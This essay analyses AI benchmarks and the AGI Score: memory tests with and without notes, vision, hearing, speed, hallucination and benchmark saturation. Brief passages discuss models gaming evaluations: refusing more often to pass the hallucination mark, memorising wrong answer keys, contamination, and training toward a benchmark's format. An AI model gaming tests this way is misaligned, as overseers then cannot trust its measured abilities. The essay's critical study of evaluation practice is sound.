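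*Continual Learning Exam* tests more than recall. It has 120 tasks drawn from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels, with later levels building on earlier ones. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent may keep notes and reusable procedures. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second attempt at each level. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the levels. These figures somewhat understate memory, because an agent that fails the first level, when it has nothing from the task to remember, also loses the other four. Still, a human professional with these results would not seem to be learning the job.

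### Whether the notes count

On a strict reading, the storage tests forbid a notes folder as an external tool, because the model has to use software to write to it and read from it. Hendrycks and colleagues also object to workarounds such as retrieval, which suggests that they would not accept a notes folder either. People take memory tests without their notebooks. If a man with amnesia used his diary to identify which of his new acquaintances is a botanist, his doctor would not conclude that his memory had recovered.

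Defenders of the permissive reading can answer that the diary is an aid the man picked up, whereas Claude Code comes with its memory and writes to it without help. The definition of AGI concerns an AI system, and it doesn't say that the system consists only of weights. As Transformer explains, the brain's hippocampus stores new memories quickly while its neocortex changes slowly, so putting a fast store beside a slow network is not obviously a trick.

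The paper's wording gives some support to the permissive side. Hendrycks and colleagues say that retrieval masks the lack of "a persistent, updatable store for private interactions", and a notes folder that the system maintains fits this description well. They also say only that a memory system "might" adjust the weights. Their one example of a forbidden tool is internet search, which could not retrieve what a user said on Monday.

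The memory moves easily between systems, which supports the strict side. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan and Taylor, who work for The Memory Company, paired fixed models with a store of written rules drawn from feedback, and success rates rose as the store filled. They also swapped the stores built by two models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and tested each model with the other's. A store that any model can read is like an office handbook, and people wouldn't usually credit a new employee with remembering what is in the handbook.

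Reynolds's rough guide for telling useful support from a crutch gives different results on different tests. Removing Claude Code's memory lowers its MetaClaw score by about 13 points, which is within the 20 points that Reynolds allows, but would reduce its scores on the storage tests to zero.

The tests are meant to find out whether a system can keep learning, which favors the strict reading, although their wording is closer to the permissive one. Yet most of them require small amounts of explicit information, such as a phone number, a plot or a set of steps, which are easy to keep in a notebook. They hardly test whether a system gets better at a job through months of practice. A system could earn most of the ten points by keeping good notes and still do badly on something like *Continual Learning Exam*.

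Whether a grader allows external notes can change the total score by the domain's full 10 points. Suppose a system has full marks in every other domain and passes every storage test with its notes, but none without them. It scores 90% if the grader forbids notes and 100% if the grader allows them, so only the second grader would announce AGI. Graders should publish both scores and say what the system had access to.

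### How many of the ten points current systems could earn

Nobody appears to have published results for the full set of storage tests on a current system, so the following is an estimate. Under the strict reading, the products people use would score 0 because their weights do not change between sessions. An experimental model that trains on its experience might pass an easy text item. O'Neill and colleagues measured 46%, far below the 90% that the word-list test requires, although their model was small.

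Under the permissive reading, six points look achievable: those for preferences, procedures, stories, episodes, short sequences and word lists. All of these can be stored as text (the Harbour cipher needs a two-line note), and saving and retrieving that text is most of what the tasks require.

The other four points are less certain. Two are for linking faces, voices and names, and a written note such as "tall, grey beard, low voice" will not reliably pick out one stranger from several. A system that saved the pictures and recordings would do better if it could compare them accurately. The film point requires a system that can follow a whole film. The design point is easy if the system may save and copy the diagram, but hard if it has to redraw it from a description. A total of 7 or 8 seems most likely, with 6 to 10 possible.

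This assumes that the grader tells the system to remember the material. Without that instruction, a system that takes notes selectively, like Fable 5, might never write down a limerick that came up in passing. The points for verbatim recall would then depend on whether it can search complete transcripts of its old sessions.

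## The other unfinished domains, measured against their pass marks

GPT-5 lost 33 points outside memory storage, most of them in speed, vision, working memory and memory retrieval. Newer models are better in many of these areas, but they earn the points only if they meet the standards that Hendrycks and colleagues set. The table lists the main standards, with the average human result in brackets where it is known. An empty cell means that the figure is missing, not that the model failed.

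| Test | Pass mark | 2025 result | Latest result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2 (is this video physically possible?) | Over 85% | Best models slightly above chance | | Not in 2025 |
| SPACE (spatial puzzles) | Over 80% (people 88.9%) | 70.8% on a subset, GPT-5 | | Not in 2025 |
| SpatialViz-Bench (rotating and folding shapes) | Over 80% (people 82%) | | | |
| CharXiv (reading charts) | Over 80% | | | |
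| ERQA (reasoning about physical actions) | Over 80% | | | |
| ClockBench (reading clock hands) | Over 80% (people about 90%) | 11.1%, GPT-5 High; 32.8%, GPT-5 Chat | 66.7%, best model, September 2026 | No |
| VSI-Bench (layout of a filmed room) | Over 80% (people 79%) | | | |
| MindCube Tiny (layout from a few photographs) | Over 90% (people 95%) | 59.7%, GPT-5 | | Not in 2025 |
| Raven's matrices in pictures | 90th percentile for full marks | Top models below most people | | Not in 2025 |
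| Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | Fewer than 15 errors | GPT-5 failed | | Not in 2025 |
| Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgement | Grader's judgement | GPT-5 failed all three | | Not in 2025 |
| Reaction time | Average educated adult | GPT-5 too slow | | Not in 2025 |
| Pointer control | Average educated adult | GPT-5 failed | 83.2% for accuracy, untimed, Claude Fable 5, October 2026 | |
| SimpleQA without search | Under 5% false answers | Over 30%, GPT-5 | | Not in 2025 |

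Researchers may well have run some of these tests on newer models. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks and Khoja work, tests models on embodied reasoning, navigation, mental visualisation, intuitive physics and puzzles, and publishes the results on a dashboard, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the dashboard's vision ranking in late 2025. But the ranking is an average of five benchmarks, so a high place doesn't show that a model reached the pass mark on each one.

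### Vision

Two of the 6 points lost in vision are for perception, and a model can't earn them without passing IntPhys 2. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes the four principles covered by the benchmark's videos: objects don't vanish when hidden (permanence), turn into other objects (immutability), jump from place to place (continuity) or pass through one another (solidity). The benchmark contrasts possible events with impossible ones, so recognising the kind of action in a video helps a model little.

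A model that only guesses gets half the answers right. If it knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and guesses the rest, it will score k + (1 − k)/2 on average. A score of 85% means it knows 70% of the answers, and a score of 55% means it knows only 10%. The best models of 2025 were therefore even further from the pass mark in the share of answers they knew than in raw score.

Video generators have made more obvious progress with physics. Stanford HAI reports that Google DeepMind's Veo 3, in a test of more than 18,000 generated videos, could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without training on those tasks. Generating a plausible video is a different skill from spotting an impossible one, so this is little evidence of how a model would do on IntPhys 2. It is more relevant to the point GPT-5 lost on image and video generation, because short, natural-looking clips are one of the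 three things graders ask for.

Earning the 2 points for visual reasoning requires passing all five tests from SPACE to ClockBench, and some of the pass marks are hard for people to reach too. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* describes 1,180 computer-generated questions about rotating and folding objects, working out what is hidden inside them, and predicting how their parts will move. People average about 82%, barely above the pass mark. Epoch AI says models score far lower, but it takes its figures from the benchmark's own paper and has not run newer models itself.

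ClockBench has the clearest record of improvement. Alek Safar built it from 180 clocks in 36 designs, with various numerals and orientations, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. At its launch in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of the clocks correctly, while five people averaged 89.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led a later leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, with 39.4%. In April 2026, Stanford HAI gave a best result of 50.1%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 66.7% by September. That is five times the best score at launch and about 13 points below the pass mark.

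Broader tests of vision also show large gains. When Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* repeated an informal test from August 2025, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did consistently well on many of the images, but Google's models of the time did not. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Roboflow's *Vision Evals* with an average of 89.4% over five tasks and ranked first on counting, reading text and reasoning. But the point for visual scanning requires connecting dots and following maps as well as counting.

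### Working memory

One of the points lost in working memory is for remembering where things are. In VSI-Bench, a system watches a video of a room and answers questions about its layout. One question is whether the stove would be to the left, to the right or behind someone standing at the refrigerator and facing the kitchen window. People average about 79%, slightly below the pass mark.

MindCube gives a system a few photographs of a scene, and the system must infer what is out of view or how the scene would look after a move. Epoch AI reports that people score about 95% on a subset of the questions and that leading models score far lower. A system must pass both benchmarks to earn the single point.

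The other visual tests involve remembering a collection of images, editing a picture step by step, and answering questions about a film up to three hours long. In one editing example, the system has to remove a dock and the middle bird from a photograph without changing anything else.

GPT-5 earned neither point for sound. In one test, the system hears a collection of voices, then another voice, and must say whether that voice was in the collection. In another test, it must say a sentence, then repeat it in a deeper voice and turn it into a question. This takes vocal control as well as memory, so a system that remembered the sentence perfectly could still fail.

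GPT-5 also lost 1 of the 2 points for combining sight and sound. Half of that part is the dual n-back test, in which a person watches one stream of items, listens to another, and reports whenever the current item matches the one two steps earlier. The pass mark is 85%. The test is hard for people because they have to keep updating what they hold in mind. A model that received both streams as a finished recording could look back at earlier items, so the grader has to present the items in real time for the result to be comparable to a person's.

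### Perception or reasoning

GPT-5 lost 3 points in reasoning, 1 of them on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player can sort each card by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. Even a perfect player makes some errors. Suppose the three rules always point to different piles. When the rule changes, the player's next choice is wrong. That leaves two possible rules, and the player will try the wrong one first half the time. Each change leads to 1.5 errors on average and 2 at most, and finding the original rule can take another 2. In a version with five changes, a perfect player would make at most 12 errors, so the pass mark of fewer than 15 errors leaves room for only a few lapses.

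Newer models would probably pass. ARC Prize lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a related set of games with unstated rules. That is a different test, though, and a model could still misread the cards.

The other 2 points are for Raven's matrices in pictures. Khoja and Hiscott blame perception for this loss, mainly because models did much better on the same puzzles in words. This is good evidence, but it doesn't completely separate perception from reasoning. Part of the difficulty of a matrix is noticing which features to compare, and whoever writes "three black triangles, then two, then one" has already picked out number, colour and shape for the model.

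Khoja and Hiscott also cite an engineer who enlarged ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse. People would hardly notice the difference. But language models usually receive these puzzles as grids of numbers, so the drop probably reflects trouble with long inputs more than with vision.

Clocks provide better evidence because the reasoning involved is easy. On the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat got 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, which reasons at length before answering, got 11.1%. Likewise, the standard version of Qwen 3-VL got 39.4% and its "Thinking" version got 14.4%. If poor reasoning were the main problem, the versions that reason more should have done better. Other differences in how the versions were trained may explain part of the gap.

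*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but that accuracy collapses when the tip stops short and the model has to extrapolate the line. This more specific fault in perception would make the short hour hand harder to read than the minute hand.

The errors reported in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 41% of clean clock images to within five minutes of the right time, but its average error across all the clean images was 63 minutes. Since the good readings add almost nothing to that average, the rest must have been off by about an hour and three-quarters on average. Errors that large suggest a misread hour hand or swapped hands rather than a slightly misplaced minute hand. When the lighting and viewing angle also varied, only 25.4% of the readings were within five minutes.

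Training data may also contribute. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* notes that most pictures of watches show ten past ten, because sellers think it looks attractive, and that clock faces are hard to describe in words. It also quotes a University of Edinburgh study that attributes the failures to perception, calculation and logical inference combined. ClockBench includes some calculation, such as adding time or converting between time zones, but a model that misreads the hands will usually get those questions wrong too.

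Extra reasoning can sometimes make up for poor perception. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four AI products could tell which way each symbol pointed on 61-symbol eye charts, and the results differed widely.

| Product | Fast mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% |
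| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% |

On a task that requires almost no logic, thinking helped Grok a great deal and made GPT slightly worse. Grok's image input must have contained enough information to get nearly everything right, or its thinking mode must have had another way to inspect the chart. The limit set by "perception" therefore varies, and some models take in the details but don't use them unless they have time to check.

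Yet more checking doesn't always help. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images and could use code and image-inspection tools. Each model tried each of the 161 tasks three times. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% compared with 59%. Models tended to differ less in how many tasks they solved at least once than in how many they solved all three times. Many failures must therefore come from unreliable inspection rather than a complete inability to see or understand the image.

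Perception seems to be the main cause of GPT-5's losses on matrices and clocks, but it is a weaker explanation for those on spatial memory. In tests from 2025, GPT-5 reached human level on some questions about measurements and spatial relations but fell well short when it had to take another viewpoint or reconstruct a scene. A model can correctly identify the stove, refrigerator and window and still not work out where they would be for someone facing the other way.

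### Hearing

GPT-5 already transcribes speech at human level. To pass, a model's word error rate (the wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken) must be below 5.83% on clear recordings and below 12.69% on harder ones. GPT-5 lost its points on sounds that a transcript leaves out. Graders ask whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, which of two chords clashes more, or whether two drum patterns are the same.

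GPT-5 probably lost its missing voice point on conversation, since natural speech is worth 2 points, natural conversation is worth 1, and it scored 2. A system loses the conversation point for long delays and interruptions, so the loss may have more to do with GPT-5's speed than with how its voice sounds.

The point lost in general knowledge may also belong with these losses. It was lost in culture, and half of that category is popular culture, which graders test partly with photographs and recordings.

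Khoja and Hiscott think AI companies could solve most of the problems with hearing if they cared more about them. Their evidence is that Sesame AI, a startup that makes voice companions, had produced better voices than the largest companies by early 2025. A small company could hardly have done this if it required a scientific breakthrough or an enormous budget. But a system can have a pleasant voice without being able to perceive rhythm or harmony, so the example supports their claim about voice more than about the other three problems. Their proposed fixes, better-labelled recordings and shorter delays, are ordinary engineering.

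### Speed

GPT-5 processes text much faster than any person, but seven of the ten speed tests depend on quick responses to small tasks, often with images or sound. In one test, the system has to output a letter as soon as a blue flash appears in a video. A person can do this in about a quarter of a second. A model usually has to receive the image, convert it into a form it can process, and produce an answer. The surrounding software and network add further delays.

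The ten highest-ranked models in Roboflow's tests took between about 8 and 13 seconds per answer in November 2026. The test questions are harder than noticing a flash, and the models probably spend much of that time reasoning, so a model set up for quick responses should be considerably faster. But to match a person's reaction time, it would have to be more than 30 times faster than the models tested.

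Speed and accuracy also conflict. Thinking mode raised Grok's score on the eye charts by 32.5 points, but time spent thinking lowers a system's score on the speed tests. A system could do well on both only by recognising which tasks need thought. GPT-5's "Auto" mode should do this, but Khoja and Hiscott observed that it sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks.

Pointer control has become more accurate. On *PointerBench* (2026), which tests whether a model can locate small targets on a screen, GPT-5 scored 23.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.2%. Fable 5 scored 97.6% on spreadsheets but only 69.6% on text. Several Gemini models scored below 5%, but *PointerBench* did not convert their coordinates to its own frame, so mismatched coordinates may largely explain these low scores.

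Models have also become better at completing whole tasks on a computer. Stanford HAI reports that the best result on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, rose from about 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance. Neither benchmark shows that a model moves a pointer as fast as a person.

In the AGI Score's examples, a system must draw as many rough circles as it can in 30 seconds, or close browser tabs one by one. A system that needs a new screenshot and 8 seconds for every click will close three tabs in 24 seconds. One that can draw 50 circles with a single command will beat everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues allow a virtual mouse but don't say whether a system may plan all its movements in advance, which could determine the result.

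A slow machine could meet the numerical mark for naming objects quickly, which is part of memory retrieval. The mark uses the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink. People are slower when the two colours conflict, and the difference must be less than 90 milliseconds. A machine that took exactly ten seconds over every word would have a difference of zero, so the grader also needs to time the slideshow of objects.

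### Hallucination and refusing to answer

Hallucination is the largest loss outside memory storage, at 4 points. A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it falsely, or refuse with a response such as "I don't know". Accuracy counts only correct answers, so a refusal lowers it as much as a false answer does. The hallucination rate counts false answers. The following example uses invented results for 100 questions.

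| System | Correct | False | Refused | Accuracy | False, of all questions | False, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Answers when fairly sure | 50 | 4 | 46 | 50% | 4% | 7% |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | None given |

The cautious system is less accurate, but it meets the 5% pass mark if the hallucination rate is a share of all questions, and fails if the rate is a share of the answers it gave. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify which, but Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as hallucinating in response to more than 30% of questions, which suggests the rate is a share of all questions.

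Some leaderboards calculate the hallucination rate in yet another way, dividing the number of false answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. On that definition, a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate gives false answers to about 40% of all questions (0.88 × 46%). Such a rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 5% mark.

A company could reach the mark without teaching its model any new facts, by training it to refuse more often. A model that refused every question would pass with a hallucination rate of zero. It would lose points for general knowledge, which limits the incentive to go that far, but a grader should still publish accuracy beside the hallucination rate. Moderate caution is more useful than refusing everything. A model that answers half of the questions and gets 92% of those right gives false answers to 4% of all questions.

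Companies have often had a reason not to train models this way, because a test that reports only accuracy can reward a guess but never a refusal to answer. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less than GPT-5 and were approaching the human rate, so a rate as high as GPT-5's was not inevitable for language models.

The rule against search matters because a model that finds the right page only has to read it correctly, whereas one without search has to recall the fact or recognise that it can't. Doroshenko (2026) reports in *AI Benchmark Digest* that in March 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.6% on a factual test with search and 78.9% on one that relied on memory. These are separate tests from the same series, so the difference is not a clean measure of what search adds. The hallucination rate can't be worked out from the 78.9% either, because the other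 21.1% could be false answers, refusals, or any mixture of the two.

A model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know matters even to users who have search, because the model has to decide when to search. If it is confident about an invented fact, it may not look it up. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions with false premises, such as one about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place. A model that notices the mistake doesn't need to search.

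### How many of the 33 points have closed

None of the latest results in the table meets its full standard, but other evidence suggests that about 2 of the 33 points have probably closed. One is for switching rules, given the results on ARC-AGI-3. The other is for generating images and video, provided that the grader accepts a video generator as part of the system.

Models seem to be closing the gap on another 6 points: 2 for visual reasoning, 2 for matrices in pictures, 1 for visual scanning and 1 for pointer control. The 2 for visual reasoning could take longest, because rapid progress on clock tasks earns nothing if a model still can't mentally fold shapes.

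The remaining 25 points have no recent measurements to judge them by: 4 for hallucination, 4 for hearing, 6 for working memory, 6 for the other speed tests, 2 for fluency, 2 for visual perception and 1 for culture. Newer models may already have earned many of them. A model that kept all of GPT-5's points and added only the 8 from gaps that have probably closed or seem to be closing would score 65%, before any points for memory storage.

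## How benchmark saturation is judged

Hendrycks and colleagues grade models against pass marks that stay the same however many models reach them. Benchmark maintainers also need a test to separate the best systems from one another. When it no longer does, they call it saturated and often replace it with a harder one. In a composite built from tests that are replaced this way, the top score can stay well below 100% for years while models keep improving.

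### Four criteria

A benchmark is often considered saturated once models reach the human baseline. But a test can still separate models above it. If people average 80%, one model might score 82% and another 97%. The baseline may also be uncertain. When ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, came out in March 2026, The Decoder reported that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median among players who completed a level, which is easier to match.

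Another criterion is that the leading scores are within statistical error of one another. On a 500-question test, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead may be due to chance. Published figures can be wrong by more than that. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. One change lowered a rival model's reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 87.8% to 78%.

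A long plateau in scores is weaker evidence of saturation, because it can end suddenly. Larger and larger models scored poorly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles for years, until companies built models that reason at length before answering. A plateau can also come from faults in the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models kept failing had checks that rejected working solutions.

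The remaining criterion is that scores are close to the highest possible on the test. This maximum can be below 100% because some answers in the key may be wrong.

### A study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues combine two of these criteria, calling a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling. They call it stagnated if the top models are statistically indistinguishable but far from the ceiling.

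They collected 60 text benchmarks from AI companies' reports, highly cited papers and targeted searches, and recorded each one's age, size, format and other properties. For each benchmark they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divided the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation index = exp(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is comparatively large. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results.

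On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the age trend was not statistically significant.

The figure of 29 depends a good deal on using the square root of the number of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is 0.93 with the square root and 0.09 with the full number, so this choice determines whether the leaderboard counts as very highly saturated or hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full number, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study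 is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. The Decoder listed launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and 0% for four leading models. The formula gives an index of about 0.96 for the highest and lowest of these scores, with the benchmark's 135 environments counted as questions, even though the models had almost the whole test left to solve.

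Larger tests were less saturated in the study, but this is partly a result of the formula, which uses a standard error that shrinks as questions are added. For someone designing a benchmark, the more useful finding is that tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of the same age.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. To score 98%, a model has to match at least 30 of the key's 50 wrong answers. It could do this by memorising them, making the same mistakes as the question writers, or guessing what a badly worded question was supposed to ask.

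Above 95%, a higher score means more wrong answers. An imperfect model could also score exactly 95% by answering 920 of the sound questions correctly and matching 30 of the wrong keys. An evaluator has to look at the faulty questions separately to tell this model from a perfect one.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a pass mark impossible to reach by answering correctly. The AGI Score requires more than 95% on GSM8K for the arithmetic points, so if 5% of that key were wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 95% and just miss them. Researchers at Stanford University (2025) warn that flawed questions can also make a weaker model look better than a stronger one.

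Even tests written by specialists can have many errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, which typically take a researcher several hours each. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar.

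Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. If all 19 faults made correct answers count as wrong, a perfect model could have scored only 62%. Someone who saw scores level off at 62% might have concluded that AI had reached a limit in research mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4 and described this as reaching the ceiling. With about 40 problems left in the tier, 98% corresponds to missing one.

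### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data included the test questions, or close copies of them. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. If it has memorised 20% of the questions and can solve 60% of the others, it will score 68% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). Rewording the questions should bring the score back towards 60%, provided the model has memorised the wording and not the solution.

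Old questions are especially risky because they have had longer to spread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed reuse questions from existing benchmarks or exams.

Benchmark makers often respond by keeping questions private. But to test a commercial model, they usually have to send the questions to the company's servers. For this reason, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes 120 of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as "semi-private" and acknowledges some risk of leakage. FrontierMath's problems are nearly all unpublished, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of them. This makes OpenAI's results harder to compare with those of its competitors, though it is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

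Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, which is too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. Their claim that secrecy isn't enough to prevent saturation is better supported, because a company can train a model for a familiar kind of question without seeing the actual test questions.

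### ARC-AGI, from below 1% to 100%

The ARC-AGI benchmark was saturated and replaced several times in a short period. In December 2025, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. A system built by adding software to Gemini 3 Pro reached about 54%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had passed 90%.

ARC Prize had already released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, by then. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026), published on 25 March, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for frontier AI.

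The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, the formula is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level and one that takes 40 gets about 6%. A model that takes 5 gets 100%, the maximum. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved many levels but used far more actions than the baseline. The choice of baseline also makes a large difference. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player needed 15, a model that took 15 would get 44% with the second-best player as the baseline and 100% with the median player.

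The table shows how quickly the scores rose. They come from ARC Prize's own tests, with the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 figures given as Alberto reports them in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | When ARC Prize or the press reported it | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | By July 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By July 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
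| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7%, or 99.9% with preserved reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 100% with preserved reasoning |

Faisal reports the latest result, which comes from the setup with preserved reasoning. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra had already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The formula gives no credit for this extra efficiency.

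Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated now depends on the setup. In a setup that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, including none. In the standard setup, which keeps only the model's own notes, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The same games could therefore still distinguish between models in September, as long as the evaluator did not preserve their reasoning.

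Some of the earlier progress may have come from training for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Practice on similar games would likely produce this pattern, but the results don't show what Anthropic's training data contained. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

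ARC Prize said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove AGI, and repeated this after Astra's result. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of what people do. ARC Prize is now considering how its next benchmark might test open-ended innovation.

### Right once, wrong the next time

A model can score close to 100% on a test and still be unreliable at the tasks in it. If the five best models each answer between 95% and 97% of 500 easy questions correctly on a single try, each gets 15 to 25 of them wrong.

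This test looks saturated by the usual criteria. The two-point gap between first and fifth place is within statistical error for 500 questions, and the index used by Akhtar and colleagues comes to about 0.89.

A single try at each question can't show why the best model missed 3% of the questions. It may always fail the same 15 and always get the others right, in which case it would still score 97% if an evaluator asked every question five times and gave credit only for five correct answers. Or it may have an independent 3% chance of failing on each try at any question, in which case it would score about 86% under that rule (0.97⁵). Real errors probably lie somewhere between the two.

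Intermittent errors matter most in repeated work. A person who asks the model to read one dial will probably get the right answer, but a company that relies on it to read a dial every hour will regularly see mistakes.

Requiring consistent success can make an old test useful again without adding harder questions. On VIALS-AA, which uses scientific images, models differed more in how many tasks they solved on all three attempts than in how many they solved at least once. Artificial Analysis gives credit on AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test outside its main index, only for tasks a model completes on all five attempts. Graders of the AGI Score could do the same, but this would raise the standard. Unless they also tested people repeatedly, they would be comparing a model's worst performance with a person's typical one.

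### What index makers do near the ceiling

A January 2026 revision of the Intelligence Index lowered the top score from 73 to 50. It replaced tests of general knowledge, programming and competition mathematics, three tests that the best models had largely mastered, with tests of professional work, factual recall and physics research. VentureBeat described the purpose as restoring room for future improvement.

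The headroom began to disappear within months. By the end of May the top score was 61, held by Claude Opus 4.8, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026). After Artificial Analysis revised the tests again in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with 53, according to an announcement archived by The Code. Both models were more capable than May's leader but scored 8 points lower because the tests had changed.

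By November, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or revised all ten of the tests in the January version. Some of the changes only selected harder questions. For CritPt, the physics test, it now uses a hard subset of 40 of the 70 problems. Artificial Analysis can also change a scale without changing the questions. It says that as models improve, it may update how the index converts Elo ratings into scores. If the range ran from 500 to 3,500 instead of 500 to 2,500, a rating of 2,500 would earn 67% instead of full marks.

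Epoch AI avoids the problem of a maximum by giving its Capabilities Index an open-ended scale. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

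A model scores 50% on average when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty (D). The slope (α) determines how fast the score rises around that point. For the ARC-AGI benchmark in Epoch AI's example, D is 145.4 and α is 0.21, so a model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72%. An equally large improvement from 160 to 170 adds only about 4 percentage points, from about 96% to 99%, so the benchmark is a poor measure of progress by then.

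Epoch AI can add a new benchmark without starting a new scale. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a new one. B's two results show how much harder the new test is, so A can be compared with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) calls this "stitching" benchmarks together. The method works only if enough models have taken more than one test, and a model specialised in one kind of task could make the comparison less reliable.

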